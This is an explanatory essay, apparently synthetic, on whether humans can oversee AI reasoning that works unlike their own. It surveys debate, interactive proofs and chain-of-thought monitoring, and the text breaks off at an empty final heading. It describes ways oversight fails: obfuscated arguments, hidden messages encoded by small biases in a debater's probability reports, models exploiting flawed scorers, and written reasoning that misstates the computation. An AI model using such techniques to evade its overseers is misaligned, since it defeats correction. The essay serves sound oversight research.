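# Can humans oversee AI reasoning that works unlike their own?

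## The question and the ideas needed to state it

Overseeing an AI system means judging its work well enough to correct, train or refuse it. People mostly do this as they would with a colleague. They look at the answer, ask for the reasons, and look into how the work was done if something seems off. In some fields, AI systems now get good answers by non-human strategies, which are ways of solving a problem that people do not use and may be unable to follow. It is an open question how much of ordinary supervision still works in those cases.

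Chess players thought the ending of king, rook and knight against king and two knights was a draw until a computer search in 1991 showed that most of its positions are wins. In one of these positions, White can force checkmate in 262 moves. A chess engine with access to a database of such endings starts by moving its king to e6, a correct move that no player can explain.

A supervisor could play Black against the engine, but losing would test the king move against only one of a vast number of defences. The engine could also print its argument, the full tree of Black's replies and White's answers to them. Each move in that tree is easy to check, but there are far too many to read. The remaining option is to check the program that built the database. It listed every arrangement of the six pieces and marked those in which Black is already in checkmate, then those from which White can mate at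 once, then those in which Black cannot prevent this, and so on backwards until nothing remained to mark. A beginner in programming can follow that procedure, and it is the reason to trust the king move. If a neural network had found the same move, the supervisor would have no such procedure to read.

### The answer, the argument and the process

The chess supervisor had three things to examine. The answer is what the system delivers, such as a move, a diagnosis or software. The argument is the case the system makes for that answer to whoever has to accept it. The process is the computation that produced the answer. Official descriptions of oversight draw on all three. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as tracking what AI agents do while in use and, after an incident, understanding what happened. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor,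 Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) adds auditing models before release.

Answers are the easiest thing to check where a good test exists. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good test. It must be sound, meaning that it accepts only true claims. Running it must take far less work than producing the answer. It must also hold up under optimisation, so that a system trained to pass it cannot learn to do so with false claims. The paper finds such tests only in formal domains: proofs a computer can check, programs it can run, and games with fixed rules. It argues that human raters fail the last condition once the optimisation pressure is high enough.

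Readers can easily mistake a model's argument for a report of how it reached its answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote before a moral verdict with the justification they then gave to users. The two did not necessarily use the same argumentation, and the justifications stood up less well to challenge. Part of this weakness may come from the set-up, since for most models the earlier reasoning was 1.5 to 5 times as long and gave the judge more material to work with. An argument can be good even if it does not match the earlier reasoning, just as a proof can be valid however its author found it. The mismatch does harm when a judge treats the argument as evidence of how the system works, and so of what it will do next time.

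Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers who have a language model can read every number inside it, record how each component responds to a prompt, and edit either one. This access still doesn't give them an explanation of how the model works. Models sometimes follow different procedures for variants of the same task, for no apparent reason, and when researchers switch off one part, others may take over its function. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls such systems "grown more than designed". Interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network compute, has explained many small mechanisms, but by his account there is still no description of what the whole network does that people can fully understand.

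### Four ways in which reasoning can be unlike ours

Calling a machine's reasoning alien can mean at least four things, and they do not cause the same trouble.

The reasoning may be *more of the same calculation*, as in the chess database, where a person could work through any single step but not all of them. The whole argument is too long to read from end to end, but spot checks are still informative, a second computer can repeat the work, and people can still inspect the process.

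An AI's reasoning may be *an unfamiliar algorithm made of familiar parts*. Suppose the task is to say whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person goes along the row, keeping track of whether the count so far is odd or even. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes another way, which suits a network with many layers. The first layer works out the answer for each pair of neighbouring digits, the next combines those results in pairs, and so on. For the row 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, the pairs give 1 0 1 0, then 1 1, then 0, which means even. Eight digits take three rounds and a thousand take ten. This method is not hard to understand once somebody has pointed it out. The danger is that a model might output the person's running tally as its reasoning while its layers do something else. Inspecting the process can correct that misleading account, but it takes some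 work.

The reasoning may consist of *many small rules summed at once*. A heuristic is a simple rule that is often right but guarantees nothing. A bag of heuristics applies many of them together and adds up their small contributions, which is how language models do some of their arithmetic. This kind of computation has no sequence of steps to describe. A complete argument would list every rule and its weight, and a shorter one might leave out the rules that decided the result. Examining the rules one at a time doesn't help much, because each is wrong fairly often even when the total is right. Someone who inspects the process may end up with an accurate list of rules that still doesn't amount to a reason for the answer. People can still check the answers themselves when the truth becomes known in time to be useful.

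AI reasoning may instead rest on *concepts for which people have no counterpart*. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that future AI systems could support their conclusions with concepts alien to human ones, or with heuristics drawn from patterns across vast amounts of data, neither of which people could follow. Missing concepts threaten all three kinds of checking. The judge lacks the concepts needed to follow the argument. A researcher who inspects the process finds a component that responds reliably to something they have no word for. The answer is also hard to test if it is stated in those terms, as a safety assessment written by an AI system might be. This forecast is about systems far more capable than people, and experiments are needed to find out whether today's models hold such concepts.

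An AI that works differently from humans also makes different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The mistake is easy to correct, but a human researcher would be unlikely to make it, so a human reviewer may not think to look for it.

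### Judges weaker than the system they judge

Oversight also shapes models during training. In training from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. This rewards outputs that look right to the raters, even when they are wrong, so the errors that remain after training will tend to be the ones that raters miss.

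The harm from using a flawed judge depends on how strongly one optimizes for its scores. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* analyzes a mild case, in which a model generates N candidate answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. The expected gain in true quality is ρ·E[max_N], where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, and E[max_N] is the gain that a perfect judge would get from the same N candidates. In a simulation with ρ = 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the flawed judge got 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain. Training a model against a flawed judge carries more risk. In experiments from 2023 that the paper cites, models trained against a fixed, learned scorer kept raising their scores while the true quality of their outputs peaked and then fell.

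Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) adds that this should hold even when the task exceeds the judge's own capabilities. The basic tool is decomposition, which splits a claim into smaller claims that a judge can check one by one. Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with it. First, some of the pieces still call for judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a purpose-built test model apply to the next real model. Second, the pieces may not be independent. If ten studies all rely on one theory of how models behave, an error in that theory undermines all of them, and a judge who counted them as ten separate pieces of evidence will have been far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues still consider decomposition useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than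 the whole.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each side will point out the flaw in the other's case, so the judge only has to examine that part closely. To test whether having an opponent helps, they compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, without an opponent.

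*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made this comparison with AI models in every role. A proposer solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the baseline, a consultant argued for its own solution, which is a fairer test than making it defend an answer it would not give. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the pairings without a gain, judges did much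 less checking of their own after hearing from the critic, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. The study covered only five pairings, and a computer can check the answers to all of its tasks, so the result may not hold for tasks where correctness is less clear-cut.

### What a transformer computes silently and what it writes down

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, networks that process text in small units called tokens. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output through a fixed number of layers, and in the usual design it produces one token. Each layer processes the whole text at once, which allows an enormous amount of computation in parallel. But the layers run one after another, so an early layer cannot use a later layer's results within the same pass. Those results can reach the early layers only as text, when the new token is added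 to the input for the next pass.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself while working towards an answer. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a model has to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. It tries 5 and 5, calculates that the product is 25, goes back, and tries 3 and 7. Each attempt builds on text that the model has already written.

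*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of how much a model can do in sequence without writing anything down. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, between two points that a person can read. For a standard transformer, it grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T is the length of the text in tokens, and D is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. The logarithms arise because numbers can be combined in parallel pairs, as in the odd-or-even example, so adding up T numbers takes about log₂ T rounds. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the paper calculates a depth of at most 11,662 at the model's maximum text length, and doubling the text adds 20. The operations counted are additions,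 multiplications and the like, so the figure can't be converted into a number of thoughts.

Theory supports the idea that writing out intermediate steps affects which problems a model can solve. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems without a chain of thought. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes a similar claim about other parallel architectures, which can handle inherently serial problems only when something makes them run step by step. This is awkward for oversight because long deductions, the kind of reasoning people are best at checking, have to pass through text at some point, while a sum of thousands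 of small rules fits into a forward pass and leaves no written trace.

All of this depends on the model's design. A model that fed its internal state back into itself, in place of written words, would multiply its opaque depth by the number of such steps. A looped transformer does a limited version of this by running a block of layers several times before it writes anything. In September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses loops. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, then found safety researchers less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Raschka wrote that month that he had no confirmation of the report but thought it was likely true, and that a looped model can still write a chain of thought. Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He is concerned instead that better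 initial training is making models much smarter without any written reasoning.

### Whether checking can do without the reasons

Many people who think about oversight start from the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) illustrates this with a maze, where checking whether a proposed path reaches the exit takes far less work than finding one that does. Cryptography has relied on this asymmetry for decades. If it holds generally, how a system finds its answers does not matter, and a supervisor should spend effort on good tests rather than on studying the system's inner workings.

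The maze is a favourable example, though, because a person can check that a path leads out by following it. Following it doesn't show that it is the *shortest* path, which is a claim about all the other paths. The claim that the king move to e6 wins is just as broad, because it covers every reply Black has, and so is the claim that a program contains no security hole.

The opposing intuition is that a judge who cannot follow an argument can only take the answer on trust. The judge learns little more from such an argument than that a capable system supports the answer. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that errors in such arguments would be impossible to identify. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judges who treated a critic's word as testimony gained nothing from this second opinion, which fits the intuition. But the critics in those pairings were also no better than the judges at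 spotting wrong solutions, so misplaced trust cannot fully explain the result.

Trust can also have good grounds. Chess players trust the endgame database because they understand the program that built it, and a long record of correct answers would give them some reason to trust it even if they didn't. But a record only shows how often a system has been right, and a supervisor deciding whether to accept a particular answer needs to know whether that answer is right.

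Which intuition is right may depend on what information the judge has. The protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) are for a judge who has a full description of the computation but is too weak to carry it out. The paper leaves open the case where the judge has no such description, as when people train an AI system to do something they do not know how to do themselves.

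## Theory: what a weak judge can verify without following the work

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can test the claims of someone far more capable. Their basic model is the interactive proof, in which a limited verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover that is trying to convince it.

Two balls look the same to a colour-blind man, but a friend says that one is red and the other green. To test the claim, the man holds the balls behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend always knows. If the balls are identical, the friend has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

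An interactive proof must be complete, meaning an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and sound, meaning the verifier will very probably reject a false claim whatever the prover tries. Neither property requires the verifier to follow the prover's work. The colour-blind man, for example, ends up sure of a difference he can't see. Strictly, though, he has learned only that his friend can tell the balls apart. If one ball had a scratch, the friend could have passed the test with two red balls.

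### Two debaters and a long sum

Debate adds a rival who can show the judge where to look for an error. Suppose two bookkeepers, Alice and Bob, have added up 14, 3, 27, 9, 5, 31, 12 and 6. Alice says the total is 117, Bob says it is 107, and the judge has time for only a few additions. The judge asks Alice for the totals of the first four numbers and the last four, and she says 53 and 64. Those do add up to 117, so if her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob disputes the 64. Alice splits it, saying that 5 and 31 make 36 and that 12 and 6 make 28. Those figures do add up to 64, and Bob disputes the 28. The judge adds 12 and 6, gets 18, and rules against Alice.

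The judge has done three additions instead of seven. Each round halves the disputed part, so with 1,048,576 numbers the judge would do 20 additions instead of more than a million. If Alice had been right, Bob could have picked any half at any stage without reaching a mistake.

For the method to work, Bob must know at each stage which half is wrong. If he picks the correct half instead, the judge checks a correct addition and accepts a false total. For this reason, *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, a requirement that may be unrealistic.

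### What debate can reach in principle

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way. To study which questions the method could settle, they replaced the human judge with a program H whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H can settle harder questions if an AI system gives it evidence to check, such as a path through a maze. The answer to question q is then yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some evidence x that H accepts. With a rival AI system arguing against the first, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is some x that H accepts whatever y the rival presents. This lets H check a claim that a path is the *shortest* one, because the rival must produce a shorter path to refute it, and if none exists, H accepts the claim.

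Longer debates add more of these alternating layers. If the number of turns can also grow as a fixed power of the question's length, a debate with perfect play on both sides can answer any question in PSPACE. This is the class of questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. It includes who wins a turn-limited game of Go and exactly how many primes lie below some huge number. The debaters can settle the prime count by repeatedly halving the range, as the bookkeepers did, until the judge has a single number to test.

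The theorem applies to the unexplained king move to e6. A supervisor who plays Black against the engine and loses learns little about the move. But if a second engine plays Black perfectly, a judge who knows only the rules of chess can tell from one game whether the move wins, because the second engine would have chosen a defence that holds if there were one.

All of this depends on perfect or near-perfect play. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. Their proposal assumes that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and they leave it to experiments to determine where that holds. In their own small experiment with images of handwritten digits, two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network. One argued for the right digit and the other for a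 wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly from six random pixels, and 88.9% after a six-pixel debate in which the lying program had to name its false digit at the start. When that program could change its answer during the debate, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%. Debate can also help human judges. In a trial by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while consultancy brought no gain.

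### Why human judgement calls for a rival

The second debater is unnecessary in pure mathematics. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can convince a limited verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. But his method needs an exact mathematical definition of the task, and many of the tasks people want to supervise have none. Whether a contract clause is fair, for example, depends on human judgement. Theorists represent that judgement as an oracle, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines as a function that takes a question and returns 0 or 1. Everyone can query the oracle, but no one can see how it reaches its answers.

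Once a computation includes calls to an oracle, Shamir's theorem no longer holds in general. *How to Avoid Debate* gives the intuition, which comes from a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Suppose a conclusion rests on a thousand human judgements and a single false one would overturn it. A verifier facing one prover would have to check all thousand, because any of them could be false. A rival prover can point to the false one, so the verifier only has to check that judgement.

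A single prover is also enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would still hold if a small fraction ε of the judgements were wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of judgements, whose size is on the order of 1/ε in the paper's best protocol. A task can sometimes be made robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Sampling doesn't help with work in which a single mistake can make the conclusion wrong, such as a proof or a security review.

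### Keeping the honest side's work affordable

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real systems don't, so a liar might win because refuting the lie would take too long. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that avoid this problem for a large class of tasks. They describe the task as a procedure of T steps, some of which require human judgement. One system carries out the procedure and writes down every step. Its rival reads the record and names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

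The honest side must do work roughly proportional to T log T, little more than the task itself takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's work grows with l log T, where l is the length of a question put to a human. The number of human judgements is constant, so a contract ten times as long would need no more of them.

People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol treats human judgement as probabilistic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system leaves out one study as flawed and gives a probability of ¾ that a human rater would agree. If the rival objects, a group of raters judges the question, and the system wins if close to three quarters of them agree.

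This version requires that, if every probability of a human saying yes shifted slightly, the probability of the final answer would shift by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements needed grows as K², and K can be as large as the number of steps when small errors add up. For a fixed K, the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work, but it is still large. For K = 1, the numbers in the published protocol come to about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step.

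### How much of the record a judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts only the bits that a judge has to read. The minimum for a given task is called its Debate Query Complexity. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the log₂ s bits that identify the gate, then one bit each for its claimed output and its two inputs, which makes log₂ s + 3 bits in all.

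If a task's answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, where n is the number of input bits. For a million input bits that minimum is about 20, which is also the paper's practical figure. The general bound is higher for long computations but rises very slowly, reaching 53 for 10¹⁵ gates, so in this respect the theory strongly favours weak judges.

The count leaves out some of the work. It assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper lists the case of limited computing power as an open problem. The count also treats the task as a fixed computation, so questions about human values would add to that work.

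### A certified output need not be a true answer

This theory does not require the steps to be ones that a person would take. A forward pass is a long series of additions and multiplications. A model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion of them for each token, and each takes some thousands of logic gates, for a total of about 10¹⁵ gates. So a debate could settle whether a given network outputs "malignant" for a given chest scan, with the judge reading 53 bits. The judge would not need to understand how the network recognises tumours, but would need a trustworthy copy of the scan and of the network's parameters, since the disputed step may use any of them.

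The judge has verified that f(x) = y, where f is the function the network computes. Checking the steps of that computation cannot show whether the patient has cancer, because no step refers to the patient, and every multiplication in a badly trained network is also correct.

The chess engine avoids this problem because the rules define winning, and a debate can be about winning itself. For a diagnosis, somebody has to supply a procedure that reaches the truth through steps a person can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras state this as a key limitation of their results. The debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people, given enough time, could check in full and find correct. A record of a forward pass doesn't meet that condition, because a person could confirm every line and still not know whether the tumour diagnosis is right. The paper leaves open what to do about computations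 that have no human-verifiable record of reasonable length. It also doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can find.

Irving and colleagues point out that a judge can check an inference without knowing what its terms mean. Their example comes from category theory, a branch of abstract algebra. Suppose the debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of the forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. If one of them then denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who has never heard of functors can see the contradiction. So a judge can check reasoning that uses alien concepts, as long as the concepts obey explicit rules. Much expert reasoning has no such rules, and Irving and colleagues admit that debates about it are hard to arrange.

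They also discuss conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence, as those from a bag of heuristics do. One side summarizes the evidence and the other challenges any part of the summary, until the dispute narrows to a single item. This works when the pieces combine by simple addition. But the method verifies only the sum, so the judge still needs a reason to believe that each rule deserves its weight.

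### When the advantage comes from data

For a learned rule, that ground is usually a track record. A network counts a certain pattern of grey towards "malignant" because the pattern indicated malignancy in the scans it learned from. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the advantage of AI systems comes mostly from such learned rules, and that the theory of debate has mistakenly treated these systems as faster computers. No physical machine is likely to solve the hardest cases of problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. When AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned which cases tend to occur in nature.

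The argument is plausible for many of the systems discussed so far, though not for the chess database, whose advantage comes purely from computation. If it is right, a record of the computation leaves out most of the justification, and the debaters would have to argue about the data as well. They could do this by halving, as with the sum. One debater states the average over a large set of cases, the other says which half of the set is wrong, and they repeat this until they reach a single case. But Irving and colleagues note that the judge has to understand how the debaters specify each subset. A judge can understand "patients over 60" but can't recognise "scans that strongly activate component 4,117", although running the network again would show which scans belong to that group.

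Lechner and colleagues also distinguish whether the honest side has a winning strategy from whether training will find it, which earlier work did not do. They model training as a long series of questions in which the debaters see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers. In this model, wrong verdicts do disproportionate harm. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best possible deterministic learner makes when the judge is always right. If the judge errs in k rounds, some sets of questions cause every learner to make on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees true answers most of the time, k false answers lead to only about k mistakes plus a smaller term.

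They also find that opposition can impede learning. On one family of questions they construct, opposed debaters who each play to limit their own worst-case regret can be wrong half of the time indefinitely, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they give little indication of how often the problem would arise in practice. But they show that a theorem can be correct about the debating game and still not hold for a system trained on it.

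### When the person doing the checks makes mistakes

Most of this theory treats whatever the human says as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop that assumption in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Their verifier is a person who questions a single AI system, does the checks personally and sometimes gets them wrong. The person does this without seeing any of the system's inner workings, which they call "verifiability without transparency".

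Their rule for accepting a claim uses three numbers for each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does it correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest system gives an adequate response.

A false claim then passes a check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), even if every botched check ends in a pass. The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by that bound. The person rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the system adapts its answers to the questions. The person accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds.

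Their worked example is a claim that two large tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give a third, C. Multiplying them by hand is tedious, so the judge instead picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C × r. If C is wrong, the two sides agree at most half the time, so q = 0.5. With c at about 0.9915 and a at 0.99, each passed check roughly doubles the evidence. Keeping false acceptance below 5% requires evidence of 20, which takes five passed checks. Zhang and colleagues calculate the five-check case, and the other rows apply the same figures to shorter and longer reviews.

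| Checks, all of which must pass | A false claim gets through, at most | A true claim gets through, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 83.0% |

Each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail by accident, so more checking is not always better. If the person also wants to accept at least 90% of true claims, the bounds guarantee both targets only with exactly five checks. Multiplying the tables out in full does worse on false claims. In the example, a person does this correctly 93.8% of the time, which could let through 6.2% of false claims. This comparison depends on how taxing each job is assumed to be, and halving the assumed load of the full multiplication brings it within both targets.

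q is difficult to obtain, although for the multiplication it follows from algebra. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule that an AI system says is free of conflicts. If the schedule has 200 requirements and a single conflict, an organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. Getting the risk of missing the conflict below 5% would take about 600 random draws, so checking all 200 requirements would be quicker. Random checks are efficient when a false claim causes errors in many places, as the robustness condition requires. For a claim like "this model is safe to release", nobody knows how to choose checks that have a guaranteed chance of exposing the claim if it is false.

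The values of c and a are also unknown. The paper's experiments used language models in place of people, and the answers that survived questioning were more accurate for only some pairs of models.

### True reports chosen for their effect

Even if every report is accurate and the verdict is right, the debate may also influence what the judge believes about other questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one debater proves it. There are many sound ways to do so, and this debater picks evidence that points towards neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about the cause, but the rival has no false statement to attack.

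Holland and colleagues measure this effect in the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate, in which a system reports a probability at every step. The protocol has to tolerate small errors in these reports, because honest estimates also vary. A system can therefore encode a hidden fact by shifting each report up or down by a small amount Δ. If Δ is small enough, the shifts barely change the system's chance of winning. But the information they carry grows at least in proportion to Δ²T over T rounds, until the record reveals a substantial part of the hidden fact. The danger lies in very long records, since a shift of one part in ten thousand would need roughly a hundred million rounds.

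The theorem measures what an observer could in principle extract from the record. It doesn't show that a human judge would notice or believe the message, so it establishes an opportunity to influence people, but experiments are needed to measure how large the influence is. The bridge example may be more worrying, since choosing between true pieces of evidence takes far fewer rounds than nudging probabilities, although the formal result doesn't directly cover that example.

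Holland and colleagues propose letting the rival also challenge the average error over the last W rounds. Because honest errors tend to cancel out while a steady bias remains, a window of 100 rounds exposes a bias about ten times smaller than a check on one round can. In their analysis, a system that reports honestly on a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a detectable bias wins less than 1%. However, the judge must examine W rounds instead of one, which uses up some of the human time that debate was meant to save.

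## Theory: reasons that cannot be given in a few checkable steps

Debate works when someone can point to the faulty step in a false argument, and random checks work when a false claim causes errors in many places. Neither method is well suited to an answer based on thousands of weak cues, because a wrong answer can also have thousands of true cues supporting it.

### Ten thousand weak cues

In an invented example, a network uses 10,000 independent cues from a scan to judge whether a tumour is malignant. Of these, 6,000 point to malignant and 4,000 to benign, and each shifts the log-odds by 0.002 in the direction it points. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the tumour is malignant. They start at 0, which means p is 50%, and the shifts from independent cues add up. The total is (6,000 − 4,000) × 0.002 = 4, so the odds of malignancy are about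 55 to 1 and p is about 98%.

A judge who starts from 50% has time for 20 cues. If the honest side picks 20 that point to malignant, the log-odds rise to 0.04 and p rises to 51%. A dishonest rival can then bring p back to 50% by showing 20 cues that point to benign. The rival can match the honest side cue for cue 4,000 times before running out. Neither side can point to an error in the other's case, because all the cues are true.

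The debaters could argue about the count instead. They would halve the list, as the bookkeepers did, until they disagreed about a single cue that the judge could look up. A judge without a second debater can take a random sample of the cues. In a sample of 400, the share that point to malignant has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 60% majority is four standard errors above an even split, so the judge will almost certainly detect it. The judge can also make a rough estimate of the total. A range of two standard errors either way puts the total between 2 and 6, and p between 88% and 99.7%. The judge would learn almost nothing from a random sample of 20, which has a standard error of 11 points, and nothing about the rest of the list from 400 cues that one debater picked.

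Sampling only works this well because the example is so tidy. The table changes one feature at a time.

| Change to the example | p that the evidence justifies | Average share for "malignant" in a sample of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 60% |
| The judge misreads 30% of the cues | 98% | 54% |
| One of the benign cues shifts the log-odds by 8 | 2% | 60% |
| The cues form 100 groups of 100, and each group reflects a single fact | 51% | 60% |
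| 5,100 cues against 4,900, each worth 0.02 | 98% | 51% |

A person has to be able to say which conclusion each cue supports. A doctor can do that for a ragged edge. If the cue is that component 4,117 is active, a person can confirm that it is active but not what that means for the patient. A judge who guesses what such cues mean will see them split evenly between the possible conclusions, whatever the truth is.

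Sampling also requires the cues to have similar weight. If one heavy cue overturns all the others, a sample of 400 has only a 4% chance of including it. A rival debater is useful because it can point to that cue.

Dependence between cues is harder to notice. The fourth row really has only 100 pieces of evidence, 60 for and 40 against, and their total is 0.04. The sample still shows a clear majority, and the judge can't tell from it that the cues overlap.

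In the last row, all the conditions hold but the majority is narrow. The judge would have to check about 8,000 of the 10,000 cues to detect it at four standard errors.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the argument does consist of steps. The bookkeeper who disputes a false total has to know which half of the sum is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument so that the opponent doesn't know where the error is.

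Researchers ran debates about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string, with people in every role. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easier physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters kept finding tricks, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. One trick was to use a vague term and settle its meaning later. The researchers countered it by letting the opponent question a teammate of the speaker. The teammate had seen the debate only up to the point where the term appeared. The researchers found no fix for obfuscated arguments.

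To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater can pick a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argue that A is true and that A implies F. One of these two claims must be false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one of them is false. An opponent who picks one of the two claims at random each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. Otherwise the judge examines a true claim and rules for the dishonest debater.

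Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no fast method is known for finding its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without learning something about the factors.

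If a judge refuses to trust long arguments, honest debaters lose too. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments about the physics problems as trees of claims. The trees already had around 30 claims when less than half of each was filled in, and the biggest disagreement about a claim at the end of a branch was between about 100% and 96% confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can say that an honest argument like these contains an error somewhere, which is also what an honest opponent says about an obfuscated argument.

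The honest debater knows the right answer but can't find the flaw in the argument it faces, because its own reasons for the answer have a different structure. A physicist may be sure of an answer because of concepts that a layperson lacks, and may trust those concepts because they worked on many similar problems. When the argument is spelled out for a layperson, it becomes long, and the physicist can no longer tell by intuition which part is weak. A model with its own concepts could be in this position with every human judge. Barnes added in the discussion that debate probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

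Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can settle far fewer questions if the debaters can do only a realistic amount of computation. The range shrinks from PSPACE to a class called MA, roughly the questions with a proof short enough to write out in full and check. Doubly-efficient debate works within that limit by requiring a complete written record.

It's unclear how often the problem would come up in practice. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wrote that the recipe might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know, and that the honest debaters in the trials might have used the wrong tactics. Irving replied that later experiments had been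 too small to detect the problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

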